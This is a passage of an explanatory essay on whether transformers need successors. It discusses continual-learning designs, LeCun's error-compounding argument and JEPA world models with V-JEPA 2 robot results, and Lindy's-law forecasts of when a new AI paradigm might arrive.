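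This is some evidence that learning in the parameters can do more than a long prompt. It also favours the transformer, because Hope was made from a trained transformer, mainly by changing its feed-forward layers. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested a similar addition to give models long-term memory. But the task was sorting short messages into categories, which is very far from learning a job over six months.

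Both designs are also untested at the scale of leading models. Kimi Linear's comparison with full attention used about 47 times as many tokens as the largest Titans run. MiniMax found that a weakness in its hybrid became clear only in larger models, and weaknesses in these designs could also go unnoticed until they are scaled up. Cost could be another obstacle, because developers now serve all their users with one set of parameters. A model that learned from each user would need a separate copy of every block that changed, or a safe way to merge what different users had taught it.

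### Companies that want a successor

Pathway sells an alternative to the transformer called Dragon Hatchling, or BDH. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued in an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are badly suited to handling time and learning from experience. She considered long prompts and retrieval inadequate substitutes for memory, and described chain of thought as glued on top of the transformer. Pathway's approach draws on "fast weights", an idea from the early 1990s in which some of a network's connections change while it runs and so act as memory it can write to.

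The BDH model with published ARC-AGI results has 150 million parameters. It can learn a puzzle's rule from the examples while answering, but so can large transformers, which score far higher. Solving separate puzzles also doesn't show the harder part of Pathway's claim, that BDH retains what it learned from one task for use in another.

Jerry Tworek came to a similar view after years at OpenAI. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of a video interview, he had firmly believed in reinforcement learning and thought in 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. The models' scores then rose quickly, but he did not see the same progress in everyday work. He came to think that training tasks and benchmarks were too alike, because researchers chose a skill, trained the model on it and then tested it on something similar. When the model failed at something new,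 it could not learn from the failure by itself, so people had to collect examples and train it again.

Tworek thinks the two existing ways for a model to adapt after release are inadequate. The model can learn flexibly from its prompt, but what it learns doesn't last. The developer can make lasting changes by continuing to fine-tune it, but this takes a lot of data and can damage older abilities. He wants to build learning into the architecture, so that the model itself determines what to keep and when to change. He doubts that reinforcement learning alone can do this. Practising a football kick is much like reinforcement learning, because each attempt gives immediate feedback, but people can also learn mathematics by reading definitions and thinking about how they fit together.

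Tworek founded Core Automation to find such a design with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini models. Anil also complains that transformers have too few layers for long reasoning in one pass. But the founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer entirely, and 机器之心 reports requirements for a new architecture but no results from one. Tworek's experience makes him worth listening to on the limits of reinforcement learning, though his business now depends on those limits being real.

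Interest in continual learning extends beyond start-ups. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al.) cites Richard Sutton when discussing models that learn continually from the world. People often use Sutton's "bitter lesson" to argue for scaling transformers, but a system that learned from its own experience would fit the lesson just as well, because it could also turn more compute into more ability.

### Could notes and retraining do the same work?

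Defenders of current models reply that a system can improve with experience even if its parameters stay fixed during use. It can keep a long record in its prompt, write notes, and search old files, and its developer can use its experience in the next round of training.

Some readers of Patel's essay in the Dwarkesh Podcast argued for retraining. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. AI models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree and thought they were already shrinking. He thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that developers hadn't made this easy to use. Another reader,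 who worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expected developers to fine-tune their models weekly and eventually daily, using more and more data from real work.

Retraining has an advantage over human learning because every copy of the retrained model has the new skill. It can therefore be worth using an enormous amount of compute to teach a single skill, which could make up for a model needing more examples than a person does. Retraining works less well for knowledge that only one user needs, such as how a particular editor likes a video to begin.

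Evidence from 2026 shows that notes and long records can help an agent considerably without requiring the model to change its parameters during the task. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem received written ideas from other groups, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning between requests.

Agents have also taken over a good deal of the longer work inside AI laboratories. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. At OpenAI, coding agent use among the top tenth of researchers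 by usage rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

These figures strongly suggest that models with fixed parameters can do valuable work, but they don't show that such models get better at a job the longer they do it. Much of the increase at Anthropic may have come from the laboratory training newer models, as Tworek would point out, rather than from models learning on the job. Software research also suits written notes unusually well, because the work is mostly text and an agent can rerun the code to check a note. Other skills, such as an editor's sense of timing, are much harder to put into words.

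A fairer test would give two versions of the same model the same job for several months. Both would have notes and retrieval, but only one would update its parameters. If the version with fixed parameters improved as quickly as the other, the case for a new architecture would be much weaker.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

In November 2026 Patel greatly shortened his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Matching those experts would include learning on the job, which he had previously given even odds of arriving by 2032.

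In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still believes that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor". However, he now expects AI to do the research that removes this weakness.

Patel's main evidence is mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving famous open problems. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord point out that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks this matters much less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants a method that works and doesn't need a new theory. He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had already used attention before 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues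 that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If progress mostly comes from combining known ideas and testing them persistently, AI may soon be very good at it.

This argument depends on having a good measure of success. For pre-training, researchers can use the prediction error on text the model hasn't seen. But a model could get much better at predicting text without getting better at learning from a month of work, so an automated researcher using this measure wouldn't necessarily move towards continual learning. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, says that defining good measures is most of the work of making AGI.

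Patel suggests some measures that come closer, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and says that people are still far quicker. The ARC-AGI-3 results make that less certain, since Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human. However, those games are small, and a model can finish one without needing to remember anything from the previous one. A better target would be a long series of related games that a player could do well in only by retaining what it learned from earlier ones. Automated researchers could optimise for that, and the design they found might be a new architecture or a transformer whose feed-forward layers keep learning during use.

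## Yann LeCun's proposal: models that predict the world in abstract form

Yann LeCun agrees that language models need a lasting memory, but he thinks their main fault is that they learn by predicting the next token. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s. He later spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and then left to found AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company builds world models, networks that predict how a situation will change, especially in response to an action.

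### The case against predicting words

In March 2024, LeCun argued at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that language models lack four abilities or have them only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, remembering, reasoning and planning. He thinks models can't learn to understand the physical world from text, because people rarely write down what every baby learns by watching, such as how objects move when pushed.

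To support this, LeCun compares how much data a child and a language model receive. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as a language model gets from its training text. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, puts the two almost level, at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. The gap closed because the training text had grown 4.5-fold and LeCun had cut his estimate of what each fibre of the optic nerve carries from 10 bytes a second to 1. A comparison that changes this much is weak evidence. Fridman also objected that language carries far more meaning per byte. LeCun accepted this, but replied that a network learns structure from repetition in its data, and video is much more repetitive than text.

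LeCun argues that an agent built on a language model goes straight from a situation to an action. He wants a system that predicts the results of many possible actions and picks the best one. It should also plan at several levels, so that a trip from New York to Paris includes getting to the airport, which starts with walking to the street, which starts with getting up from a chair. A language model can write the higher-level steps because many people have described such trips, but words can't specify the muscle movements.

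Some of LeCun's 2024 argument is out of date. He listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use as things language models were not good for, but models have since solved famous open problems while running their own code. In his 2026 slides, he accepts that AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asks instead why it can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager can. This is a serious gap, but it counts for less under the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, which leaves out physical skill.

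### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument is mathematical. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded in 2024 that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

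The arithmetic is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it rests on three assumptions: every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. If a model can notice and correct its errors, the assumption about recovery fails. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let r be the chance that a model that is off track returns with the next token. The probability p of being on track then changes by

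pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₙ + r(1 − pₙ)

and settles at r/(e + r), however long the answer becomes. The table uses an error rate of 1% throughout.

| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Errors are equally frequent in all three rows, but the lower rows measure only whether the model is on track at the end, regardless of earlier mistakes. That is usually what matters, since a mistake in a draft does no harm if the final proof is valid.

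The Navier–Stokes agents produced 130 billion output tokens. If any single wrong token had made them fail, their chance of success would have been below 1 in 10⁵⁶, even at an error rate of one in a billion. They succeeded because they could drop failed attempts. Someone made this point in the forum thread *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, replying that "inner monologue works". Models do better when they write out their reasoning, even though this means producing more tokens.

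But recovery depends on the model noticing its error. In the cup game, no later swap reveals a wrong note, so the model has almost no chance of recovering unless it goes back and checks. LeCun's formula therefore describes this kind of task fairly well.

The assumption that errors are independent can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers the case where earlier mistakes stay in the text and make later ones more likely. In its simple formula, an error rate that starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% per step reaches about 0.7% by step 200. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors matter less than LeCun assumes, because only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant text. If only those tokens carried the 1% risk, a 100-token answer would be right 91% of the time. But if their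 share stayed at 9%, the probability of a correct answer would still shrink exponentially with length, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest, but have not measured, that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. Neither group fitted its formula to data.

LeCun has called independence "a very strong assumption". He stated that assumption when he repeated the formula in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, but he left it out of his April 2026 slides.

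Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a more serious problem, in how models learn. Their test uses a graph in which several paths lead out from a start node and only one reaches the goal. The model is given all the links and must list the nodes on the right path. Working backwards is easy, because only one path leads from the goal to the start. But during training the model is also given the correct nodes up to each point, so after the first step it can look up the only link that leads onward. It learns this shortcut and never learns to choose the first step, which requires looking ahead.

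Transformers and Mamba both failed this test. Training them to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings. The result supports LeCun's doubts about next-token training, but it doesn't reveal a fault in the transformer. It also applies less directly to reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards the finished answer rather than each token.

### How a JEPA works

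In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, mainly for video and other sensory data. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. Suppose wind is moving some leaves, and a pixel is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1). A network that has to give one answer minimizes its average squared error by predicting grey (0.5), which blurs the picture. Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one of the possible pictures, but they still have to work out the details of every leaf.

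A JEPA predicts a summary of the next frame instead. An encoder, E, turns each frame into a vector. A predictor, P, takes the vector for the current frame, x, and an action, a, and predicts the vector for the frame that follows, y. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the loss for a recent version, which in simpler notation is

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR(E)

For example, the vector might contain a ball's position and speed but nothing about the leaves behind it. If the predictor outputs (4, 1) and the encoder turns the next frame into (4.2, 1), the squared error is 0.04, however the leaves moved. The encoder learns to leave them out, without being programmed to, because they are hard to predict and would raise the loss.

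This creates a new problem, called collapse. The encoder could give every frame the vector (0, 0). The prediction error would then be zero, but the network would have learned nothing.

The term R(E) prevents this by penalising vectors that carry too little information, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In LeCun's recent method, SIGReg, the penalty is small only if the vectors for different frames spread out in a bell curve along every direction tested. Identical vectors form a single spike, so they get a large penalty. An older method, distillation, produces the targets with a second encoder, which is a slowly moving average of the main one. Training never adjusts the second encoder directly. Distillation works well in practice, but according to LeCun's 2024 slides, researchers don't completely understand why.

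To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal. It then tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and looks for the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

minimise ‖P(z, a₁, …, a_T) − z_goal‖ over the actions a₁, …, a_T

Here z is the vector for the current image. The search starts with random actions, keeps the best, samples new ones close to them and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

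### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues tested this at Meta in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting the vectors for hidden parts of each clip, with distillation to prevent collapse. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, along with data on the arm's movements.

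The researchers used the resulting model to control robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns to copy recorded actions. The table shows average success rates, with 10 trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
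| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as Octo on every task, although Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2's predictor from about 23,000. The individual success rates are rough. For instance, the robot had a higher success rate at placing a box than at grasping one, although placing a box requires grasping it.

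In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many options. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cosmos. It has 7 billion parameters, against about 300 million in V-JEPA 2's predictor, so some of the difference in speed comes from size. The researchers also believed they were the first to report using Cosmos to control a robot, so nobody had yet worked out how to do it well.

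V-JEPA 2 is still far from being able to clear a dinner table. For pick-and-place tasks, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The predictor's errors build up when it predicts many steps ahead, so LeCun's objection to language models also applies to his own design. The robot takes a new picture after every action, which corrects the errors much as a proof checker or a failed test does for a language model.

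### LeCun's work in 2026

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, describes earlier JEPAs as fragile because they needed complicated losses or pre-trained encoders. Its model learns directly from pixels with only the two terms in the formula above, and developers have to tune one loss setting instead of six. It has 15 million parameters and trains on a single chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks and performs about as well on a range of control tasks. This makes the method more practical, but such tasks are much simpler than housework.

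Planning over long periods remains difficult. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* uses LeWorldModel's design in a planner whose steps are whole skills instead of small movements. The planner needs fewer predictions for the same task, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

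Another weakness is the handling of important events that can't be predicted. If a car ahead may turn left or right, the encoder has to keep that information, but a predictor with a single output may output something between the two, an abstract version of the blurred picture. LeCun's original plan includes an extra variable that would let the predictor produce several futures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a JEPA that predicts probabilities, but says researchers have tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

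Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion. The company wants to build systems that model anything with sensors, from aircraft engines to human organs. Tech Times also reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the idea of predicting in abstract form but showed that current models are brittle. AMI Labs has disclosed little about its own models, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The public evidence for JEPA therefore comes mainly from Meta and universities, and it doesn't yet show whether AMI Labs can outdo the best video and robot models of 2026.

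### Transformers trained for a different purpose

V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are transformers that use the rotary position codes found in many language models. The predictor for the robot has 24 layers and predicts one time step at a time, feeding each prediction back in as input, much as a language model does with tokens. LeCun therefore disagrees with the rest of the industry largely about what a network should learn to predict and about the planning system around it.

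LeCun's experience with images supports the same conclusion. He told Fridman that networks trained to reconstruct damaged pictures learned poor representations, while the same networks trained with labels learned good ones. "The architecture is good," he said. For video, V-JEPA 2, with about a billion parameters, recognised 75.3% of the actions in a test of motion, against 56.1% for VideoMAEv2, a transformer trained to fill in missing pixels. The two models were trained on different data and tested differently, but the gap is large.

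However, LeCun expects to need new structure at a higher level. He told Fridman that planning at several levels would require a specific architecture, and that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander disputes the common view that arguments like LeCun's mean AGI must be far away. He asks how long the world would have to wait for another advance as large as the transformer, then nine years old. He doesn't try to show that language models are enough.

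His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose the transformer has been the leading paradigm for A years, and that today is a random moment in its reign. The share of the reign that has passed, f, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The whole reign lasts A/f years, so more than t years remain if f is below A/(A + t). This gives

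P(wait longer than t) = A/(A + t)

With A = 9, the probability A/(A + t) is one half at t = 9, so the median wait is nine more years. The probability is three quarters at t = 3, so there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within three years. The next table applies the formula to several milestones on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
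|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes from the middle two rows that even someone who thinks a new paradigm is needed should see a 25% chance of it arriving within three to five years. Many people who trust language models to reach AGI expect it to take about that long.

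The choice of row matters more than the formula. LeCun would keep deep learning and even the transformer, so nine years may be too long a reference period for his proposal. Marcus's proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic software might require a larger change. Choosing a row requires knowing how much is missing, and the two sides disagree about that.

The rule is also hard to test. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, it would have given a median wait of nine more years for the next advance on Alexander's list. The actual wait was 34 years, and the rule would have given a wait at least that long about a one-in-five chance. A forecast this broad is seldom clearly wrong, and the list has too few events to check it. Alexander also chose the events with hindsight, as steps that led to today's language models.

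Alexander regards his figures as an upper limit, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI increasingly helps them. If research effort had doubled every three years since 2017, and progress depended on total effort instead of time, the median wait would fall to 2.7 years. The easiest ideas may already have been found, but Alexander replies that in other fields, growth in the number of researchers has usually made up for this.

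I think the weakest step is assuming that a new paradigm would be the right one. The formula estimates when another advance as large as the transformer will arrive, but that advance might not supply what is still missing for AGI. If only half of such advances would, the chance of getting one that does within three years would fall from 25% to about 12%.

Alexander also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once someone finds it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to build up their computing power, which they now have. He adds that if language models stopped improving, the laboratories would try the alternatives already available, and JEPA is one of them.

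But a laboratory would also have to learn how the new method scales. Training V-JEPA 2 on 22 million videos instead of 2 million raised its average score on six recognition tests by 1 point, and more than tripling the size of its encoder added 1.5 points. Nobody can predict from such figures how well the model would perform with a thousand times the compute. Even with transformers, developers used the wrong balance of data and model size for two years before DeepMind corrected it.
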